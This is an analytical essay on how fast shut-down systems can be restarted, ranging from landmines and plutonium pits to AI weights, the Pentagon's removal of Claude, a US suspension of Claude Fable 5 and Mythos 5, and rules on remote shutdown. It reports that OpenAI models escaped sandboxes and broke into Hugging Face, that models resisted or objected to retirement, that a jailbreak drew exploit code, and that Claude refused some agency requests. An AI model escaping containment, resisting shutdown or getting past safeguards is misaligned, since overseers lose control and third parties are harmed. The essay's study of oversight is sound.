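The Ottawa Treaty's condition on withdrawal is meant to stop countries from dropping the landmine ban when they most want to break it. But it also gives a country that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine waited too long to withdraw and has instead declared the treaty "suspended" for the duration of its war with Russia, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

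*Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, on the Polish Ministry of National Defence's website, recommends leaving the treaty. It argues that the threat from Russia and Belarus has grown and that the four countries' forces need "flexibility and freedom of choice". Russia never joined the treaty, so its neighbours had given up mines while their main rival kept them. After 2022 they saw this as a greater risk. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, attributes Finland's decision to leave to several causes, including political shifts in Finland and the United States, but gives most weight to new assessments of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine.

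Opponents of the withdrawals argue that mines kill children as well as soldiers and go on killing after a war ends. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) objects that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, told Mines Action Canada (2025) that such treaties exist to limit what states do in war, so it is bad faith to leave as soon as a war looks possible.

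Global Rift reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Most of this harm happened in places where armies and armed groups had kept little record of where they laid mines. Finland says it will keep its mines in storage during peacetime. If it accurately maps any it lays, the harm to civilians should be smaller, though a retreating army may not have time to do so. Gabelnick's objection is harder to answer, because if members leave a ban whenever they expect to need the weapon, the ban restrains only the countries that don't need it.

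Finland found it easier to leave the landmine treaty than to replace the mines it had destroyed. It had destroyed about a million after joining the treaty in 2012. In April 2025 it announced that it would leave, and nine months later it was free of the ban but had no mines to use. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million. It expects to sign contracts by late 2027, with production starting in 2028.

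### Rebuilding a plutonium industry

The United States has been trying to restart large-scale production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. That production stopped in 1989, when the Rocky Flats plant halted work. Contractors demolished the plant and finished cleaning up the site in 2005, and most of the land is now a wildlife refuge. But the government kept the plutonium, the designs and thousands of pits from old warheads. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico also kept some ability to make pits and produced about 30 between 2007 and 2011.

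Since 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department branch responsible for warheads, has planned to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River. GAO judged in 2023 that this was probably NNSA's largest investment ever in weapons production. NNSA has set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main Savannah River building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). It expects to finish the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035.

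Congress required Los Alamos to make at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. The agency would not tell The Washington Times (2025) whether it was meeting these quotas, because the answer was classified. In 2026 it announced a faster programme, with a target of 100 pits by December 2028. This is still slightly slower than the pace Congress set, since making 20 pits in fiscal 2025 and 30 in each of the next three years would produce 110 by September 2028.

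Whether the country needs new pits so soon is disputed. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, knew too little about how plutonium ages to rule out problems and called for production to resume "expeditiously". Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026) reports more recent research which found that pits are ageing slowly. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse the agency of cutting safety corners to solve a problem that does not exist. Slow ageing makes replacing old pits much less urgent. New types of warhead may still need pits of a new design, but that argument for production depends on whether the country needs the new warheads.

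The restart is slow partly because the government chooses to accept less risk than it once did. It began building Rocky Flats in 1951 and opened it the next year, under far weaker rules on radiation, waste and fire. A government frightened enough to accept those conditions again could probably restart much sooner than 2035. The obstacles to a restart therefore weaken in a crisis, when a government is most likely to want one.

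### How long a restart takes

| System | What the shutdown removed | What remained | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical weapons | The declared weapons and the plants that made them | A chemical industry and the knowledge of how to make them | No restart so far; probably a few years |
| Finland's landmines | About a million mines | An arms industry and a trained army | About three years from announcement to planned production |
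| US plutonium pits | The main factory and most of its workforce | Plutonium, designs, old pits and one laboratory | About 17 years from the 2018 plan to full capacity |
| Metsamor reactor | Nothing essential | The reactor | Between two and three years from the decision |
| GPT-4o in 2025 | Access for users | The weights and the software to run them | About a day |

Finland destroyed its mines and the United States demolished Rocky Flats, and both governments are now paying to replace what they lost. Destroying a system delays a reversal but cannot prevent one if the state later decides it needs that system.

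A strict withdrawal clause does not guarantee that countries will stay in a treaty either. Countries can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention faster than the landmine treaty, because it requires only 90 days' notice and does not delay withdrawal until a war ends. Yet none of its members had left by the time the United States destroyed its last declared weapon in 2023. Armies have found chemical weapons of limited use against troops with masks and protective suits, and almost every country has joined the ban, so a country that left would gain little and be almost alone. Landmines, by contrast, are cheap and useful to a small army facing a large one, and Russia, China and the United States never gave them up.

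A shutdown is most secure when the system has also lost its value. If the system is still valuable, the practical aim is to make a restart slow enough for others to notice and respond. For example, OPCW inspectors would have a chance of seeing a new chemical weapons plant before it had produced a large stockpile.

### Keeping the weights of a retired model

A retired AI model whose developer has kept the weights is closer to Metsamor than to Rocky Flats, but restarting it takes far less work. The developer needs computing power, working software and a decision to bring the model back. Claude Fable 5 returned to service in 2026 after a shutdown.

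In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its public models and of any model it puts to significant internal use after that date. It cites four drawbacks of retiring models: some users value a particular model, researchers still have things to learn from old ones, some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and, most speculatively, models may have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors" and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

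These reasons make sense in the ordinary case, when a company retires a safe model to free computing capacity. Some apply better than others to a model that a government has ordered shut down because it is dangerous. Research is the best reason to keep such a model, since investigators would need the weights to find out what went wrong and whether newer models have the same fault. User preferences are a reason to restore access, which the order was meant to prevent.

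The argument about models' behaviour is more uncertain. Anthropic hopes that models will be less inclined to resist retirement if it handles retirement in ways they find less troubling, and preserving the weights may help. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an essay its author calls unfinished, argues that retiring models is itself harmful. In its data, older Claude models object to their retirement more strongly than newer ones, and Starlight suspects that the newer ones have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. The evidence is largely what models say when asked, which may not predict what they would do. If preservation does make a model less likely to resist, it makes the shutdown safer but also easier to reverse.

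Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights has no exception for a model that proves dangerous. If a government ordered such a model "shut down" without saying more, the company could therefore retire it but still be able to restore it within days, and the weights would remain exposed to theft. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests that someone else should be ready to take over the weights if Anthropic ceases to exist. For a dangerous model, this would be a safety measure, because the weights might otherwise pass to whoever bought the company's assets.

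Ordering the company to erase the weights would slow a restart, but not as much as demolishing a plutonium plant would. A developer that kept its training data and code could train a similar model, and the computing needed to do so falls every year. No one can yet verify that every copy is gone. Erasure would also destroy evidence that investigators need, and it could not be undone if the model turned out not to be dangerous.

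A regulator could instead let the company keep the weights but make them hard to use. The company could store them encrypted and offline, with the key split between itself and an outside body, and a restart could require a new safety review. Reversing the shutdown would then take weeks or months and need the agreement of someone who does not profit from the model. The order should also set a date for the regulator to decide whether to erase the weights, although such dates can easily slip, as happened with the smallpox stocks that were due for destruction in 1999.

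## Removing an AI model from US military operations

The US Department of Defense needed more than seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude, whereas Anthropic can restore a retired model within days. The department, which the Trump administration now also calls the Department of War, had to find replacements, approve them for classified work and rebuild the software that depended on Claude.

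Several civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it almost at once, and the Treasury had removed it within a week, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. These agencies had no grace period and probably had much less software built around the model.

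### How Claude became part of military work

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Claude made for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. One partner, Palantir, hosted Claude on secure military networks and ran it inside the Maven Smart System. Claude sorted satellite images and drone footage, and helped analysts identify possible targets. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) relays a BBC account of this work.

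The Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for Top Secret work. In June 2025, officials also approved its model, Claude, for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified computing.

Military staff built their own tools on top of Claude. The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes automated chains of tasks and agents that sifted through vast amounts of data. A new supplier could deliver another model, but the military itself would have to rebuild or adapt these tools.

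Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it. The Pentagon accepted the limits for about two years without treating them as a security problem.

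### The quarrel over two limits

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the military's unclassified work. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought AI was too unreliable for such weapons and argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with data about Americans.

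Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites a senior government official who said it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or a fully autonomous weapon. The official said the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

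Two other episodes added to the distrust. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

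The Pentagon had good reason to reject any arrangement that required a commander to phone a supplier during an operation. This objection is weaker against a fixed ban, because both sides can read the ban in advance, although they may still disagree about what it covers.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for defence. The first threat implied that Claude was too risky for the military to use, even though the second implied that it was too important to lose. Amodei refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

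### From the order to the deadline

About an hour after Trump's order of 27 February, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, though the government later conceded that no law gave him that power.

The US military kept using Anthropic's products after the first strikes on Iran. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, discussed replacing the products in use in the Iran operations. Just starting the replacement would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

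On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer implemented Trump's and Hegseth's orders in a memorandum, ordering every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The memorandum also applied the ban to defence contracts, and the Pentagon told contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic.

The ban had gaps. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains that, according to government lawyers in the California case, Hegseth's designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. Contractors could also use Claude as a general tool to write software for a military system, though the system itself could not contain Claude. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security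 Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

### What slowed the replacement

Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that when the dispute became public in February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, but the military was not yet using their models for sensitive classified tasks. A senior official admitted that the competing models were "just behind" Claude in specialised government uses. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from all three companies as replacements on classified systems.

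Every new model also needs approval. Before the military uses a version of Claude, the Pentagon and the companies that host it test its security and its performance on realistic tasks. A replacement would need similar checks. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) gave the longest public estimate of how long the change might take.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. Reconnecting everything around the model was harder. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to The Star, and its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion. Two models can give equally good answers in different forms, and a program that expects one form may fail when it receives the other. If each step in a ten-step chain of tasks has a 95 percent chance of working unchanged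 with a new model, only about 60 percent of such chains would work from start to finish, and engineers would have to test all of them to find the ones that fail.

A Pentagon technologist told The Star that some staff were deliberately "slow-rolling" Claude's removal because they were using it to build automated tasks. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had made. StratNews Global's *‘Anthropic’s Claude Model The Best,’ Pentagon Staffers Reluctant To Give It Up* reports that staff, former officials and contractors thought Claude was better than the alternatives.

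They also had reason to think the order might not last. The two sides were still exchanging contract drafts on 4 March, and on 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation before her. Someone who expected a settlement could save months of work by waiting a few weeks. But the Marine Corps did not wait. Colonel Arlon Smith said on 20 March that the service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

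Under the 18-month estimate, the work would have ended in September 2027, almost a year later than the Pentagon says it finished. People who like a system have a reason to overestimate how long replacing it would take, and the official in charge of removing it has a reason to report quick progress. The estimate may also have covered more work than the Pentagon eventually did, such as rebuilding every tool to its earlier standard. Even so, it was a poor guide to how fast the department could move under presidential orders, with several large companies competing for the work.

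### Whether use ended in October

On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael told reporters that the remaining tenth of the classified work would move to other suppliers by the end of the month. Vincent quoted him as saying that all the work on Maven and Palantir's systems had moved "months ago". In October, Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

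According to 吳, several sources gave the BBC a different account of the final months, saying the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. A former defence official said that removing such systems is difficult and painful once they are part of larger ones.

The sources contradict Michael's timetable, and they cast doubt on what he said about Maven if the work on Iran ran through that system. He may have counted work as moved once a new model was available, even if some staff still used the old one. The October statement is consistent with the sources if the last use ended just before officials made it. The systems are classified, so outsiders cannot check either account.

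It is also unclear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had reason to praise its competitors. Another US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let staff build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

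### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth based the supply-chain label on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
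| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Motive | The law concerns hidden, hostile acts, not open positions on a contract | The supplier's motive does not matter |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
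| Milder measures | Hegseth did not properly consider any | Hegseth could choose a clean break |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Left the designation in force |

The government's case in California rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced detailed evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might hide a fault in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

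Lin also doubted that officials believed their own warning. A few days before Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk, he had threatened to force the company to supply Claude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed using Mythos in other sensitive work. Lin concluded that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

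In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as MeriTalk reported. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

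In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good. In response to evidence that the company has no kill switch, he argued that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old model forever, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new one through training.

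Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive acts meant to cause harm, because the 2018 law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She worried that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, describes this concern. A company that replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

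The two rulings are partly compatible. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower law. They conflict on why the Pentagon acted, and Lin's account fits better with the 4 March email and the talks about Mythos. The majority's point about future versions is sound, but it applies to every company that trains a model for the military. Anthropic differed because it had openly named two uses it would not accept, and treating that openness as a danger gives other suppliers a reason not to voice their doubts. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

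The litigation did little to slow the removal. Lin's order in March expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout.

### A new supplier for the same capability

The Pentagon gave up Claude but kept the capabilities it provided. Suppose using AI on classified networks is worth 10 units a year to the military with Claude and 9 with the best replacement. By changing models, the military would lose 1 unit a year and have to do the work of moving, while giving up AI would lose it all 10. An official could readily accept the first loss and refuse the second, so the removal of Claude is poor evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a danger that all advanced models shared.

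Replacing Claude also did not remove any known fault. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons applied to all the leading models, and the Pentagon wanted replacements without Anthropic's limits. Losing those limits may reduce restraint only slightly in practice, since Anthropic could never enforce them technically and the military still has to obey the law.

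The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war for months after calling its maker an unacceptable threat to national security. If officials believed this, they knowingly accepted a serious danger because the system was too useful to stop using. They accepted little danger if Lin is right that the threat was a pretext. Even if officials believed the threat was real, the danger was that a supplier might interfere with the military's own tool, rather than an accident that would harm people outside the military, such as those living near a reactor or a missile silo. Supplier interference was a concern behind the presidential memorandum that bars vendors from disabling government systems.

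The episode is better evidence of how long it takes to replace a model. The Pentagon took months and missed its own deadline, even though it had the president's order, a supplier that had offered to help and competitors whose models were nearly as good. But it was changing models while operations continued. It could probably have cut off access to Claude within days, as the Treasury did, if it had been willing to let the work stop.

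## Who can order an AI model switched off

The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude, but on 12 June 2026 the US government took two newer Claude models offline for every user in a single evening. It was the first time the government had forced a frontier model (one of the most capable available) out of service. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., three days after it released both models. The government lifted the order 18 days later.

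With the order, the government claimed the power to cut off the public's AI at once. A week earlier, President Trump had signed a memorandum meant to stop any company from cutting off a model that US forces depend on. It required agencies to make sure that no supplier could shut off their AI.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic supplied it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through this programme by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

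Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how researchers at Amazon bypassed the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

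The Commerce Department responded with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. It barred every foreign national from both models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, though its other models kept working.

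The government never published its evidence, and its letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

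David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to patch the jailbreak. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the two accounts cannot both be true, but they can if Anthropic declined to patch the flaw because it considered it trivial. In that case, the two sides disagreed mainly about who decides whether a flaw is serious.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but they don't show what else the same technique might have unlocked. Anthropic also had a great deal to lose, because it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But it says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

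### Why the shutdown was quick

Export controls let the Commerce Department act without first holding a hearing or proving its case. They also worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers that it or its partners controlled. That same week, the Chinese company Moonshot released a capable model, Kimi K2.7-Code, for anyone to download. An order to Moonshot could not have switched off copies people had already downloaded.

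The department that gave the order didn't depend on either model. When the Pentagon removed Claude, it had to rebuild its own tools during a war, but in June the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers. Those customers had also been able to build around the new models for only three days. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but most of them could go back to the model they had used the week before.

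Officials had asked Anthropic to exclude only foreigners, but the form of the order led to Americans being cut off too. It is unclear whether officials expected this. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, so the next order might have a much smaller effect.

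### Why the shutdown was short

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", including organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

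It is unclear how these steps satisfied the Commerce Department. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained what Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. Foreign nationals regained access along with everyone else. This suggests that the government was really worried about the jailbreak and used nationality as a legal route to a shutdown.

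Patching one jailbreak takes much less time than replacing a reactor's heat supply, and Anthropic had kept everything it needed to restart the models. The suspension also offered only a limited gain in safety if attackers could use other models. Suppose criminals would have used Fable 5 in 1,000 attacks a year, and 950 of those would have worked just as well with a different model. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then prevent at most 50 attacks a year.

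Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber-attack in two of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos in three. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. Krikorian accepts that such results do not prove that other models match Mythos, but they do show that its abilities were no longer unique.

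The shutdown also took a useful tool away from defenders. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws that the earlier version of Mythos found in Firefox, and more than 80 security leaders called the order reckless. But some of the same evidence supports the government's concern. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and only 97 had patches. Attackers could not readily use most of the reported flaws. Even so, if a model finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, an attacker with the same model will have many targets.

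### No published threshold

Krikorian objects that the government had published no threshold for shutting down a model and no technical finding about this one. Anthropic had no formal way to contest the decision, and nobody independent reviewed it. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks before he signed this one.

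Just Security blames earlier decisions for part of the improvisation. In January 2025 Trump cancelled an order by Joe Biden under which the Commerce Department would have collected the results of companies' safety tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc" in August.

The government had an argument for acting first. If a jailbreak really let anyone attack banks or power stations, attackers could use it during a month of hearings. A published threshold can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw. These are good reasons to let officials suspend a model before proving their case, but they don't justify withholding an explanation afterwards. A law could let an emergency order take effect at once and expire after, say, ten days unless officials gave written evidence to an independent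 reviewer.

Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and wants Congress to create a transparent procedure for doing so. Two days before the shutdown, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing by outsiders. Some critics thought the company had brought the order on itself by warning so often about the dangers of AI.

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four things:

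- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, since asking a model to fix flawed code takes little skill. The companies would therefore have to decide how to combine the scores before a government could use the scale to judge when to act.

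The first criterion compares a jailbroken model with tools that are already widely available, including other companies' models. If several companies release equally dangerous models at about the same time, a jailbreak of any one of them will seem to add little danger. A government that relied on this comparison might never find a reason to stop any of them, even if together they had made attacks much easier. The government would also need a limit on what any model may do, regardless of what competing models can do.

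The government soon found that it could restrict a model without issuing an order. In late June, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to customers the government had approved, and OpenAI did so. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has good reason to agree. An informal request also leaves even less on the public record than the letter to Anthropic did.

### Memorandum 11 and the ban on remote shutdown

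On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions. A company may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

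The rule concerns capability, so a supplier could break it by keeping a shutdown switch that it never uses. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the government could approve such a switch. The memorandum mentions approval at the end of a long clause, where it may apply only to modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says that nobody may disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval, which suggests that a supplier may at least request it.

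The memorandum gives orders to agencies and does not bind companies directly. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate its policies. Agency heads can set up a process for granting exceptions of up to a year when national security requires them. The Pentagon could therefore keep using a model whose maker broke the rule, if the model was valuable enough.

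For a model installed on a closed military network, the rule may change little. Anthropic had already shown in its dispute with the Pentagon that it could not access Claude on such a network. The rule matters more when the military uses a model that runs on the developer's own computers. If the developer discovers that the model sometimes deceives its users, it can withdraw the model from the public within minutes, but it would need the government's consent to withdraw it from the military, and perhaps even to install a safety patch.

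The developer could still warn the Pentagon, decline to renew the contract or refuse to supply the next version. But the memorandum does not say who must answer a warning, or how soon. It defines "AI incident response" as dealing with malfunctions and attacks, but the public text never uses the term again. A classified annex may set out a procedure.

The case for the rule is strong. A model that stops during a battle could get soldiers or civilians killed, and an enemy could try to hack any remote off switch. Unlike a company's executives, commanders answer to elected leaders. An arms manufacturer cannot disable shells it has delivered, and the government wants the same assurance about software. It also wants several suppliers for each purpose, so that losing one does less damage.

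Suppose that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a hidden fault that would do 500 units of harm, which the developer could prevent by switching the system off. There is also a 2 percent chance that someone wrongly uses the switch during an operation, doing 400 units of harm. The switch prevents 5 units of expected harm a year and causes 8, so the military is better off without it. Without the switch, officials can still stop the system when the developer warns them of a real fault. If they do so in four out of five cases, they prevent 4 of the 5 units, but if they do so in only one out of five, they prevent 1. With these illustrative numbers, it is right to remove the switch either way, but the remaining danger depends on how often officials act on warnings.

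Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, broadly support the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who led the National Security Agency's work on responsible AI, explains that the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot easily abandon. He writes that a system should be tested before use, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong". The memorandum requires that agencies be able to monitor their systems and take corrective action, so it gives the government the power to switch them off.

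Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He agrees that human commanders should be accountable for how they use AI. But he thinks accountability works only if the people in charge respect outside checks, and he doubts many people trust this administration to do so.

Other countries had reason to want a similar guarantee. Some allied governments and companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems when the June order cut them off. The French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation dependent on foreign technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security points out that the United States had made Anthropic cut off allies' access, which the memorandum says no supplier may do to American forces.

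### What OpenAI did when its own models misbehaved

Before a model goes on sale, its developer has almost complete power to stop it, but first has to notice that something is wrong. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped from the isolated computers they were running on and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

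OpenAI could have stopped these tests at any time. In late May, one of its teams saw models gaining unauthorised internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who dealt with a related fault in early July did not understand the wider danger. OpenAI began halting the tests on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the team first saw the problem and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

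OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a training run or test and who can approve a restart. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as the congressional panel on nuclear weapons safety recommended in 1990. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

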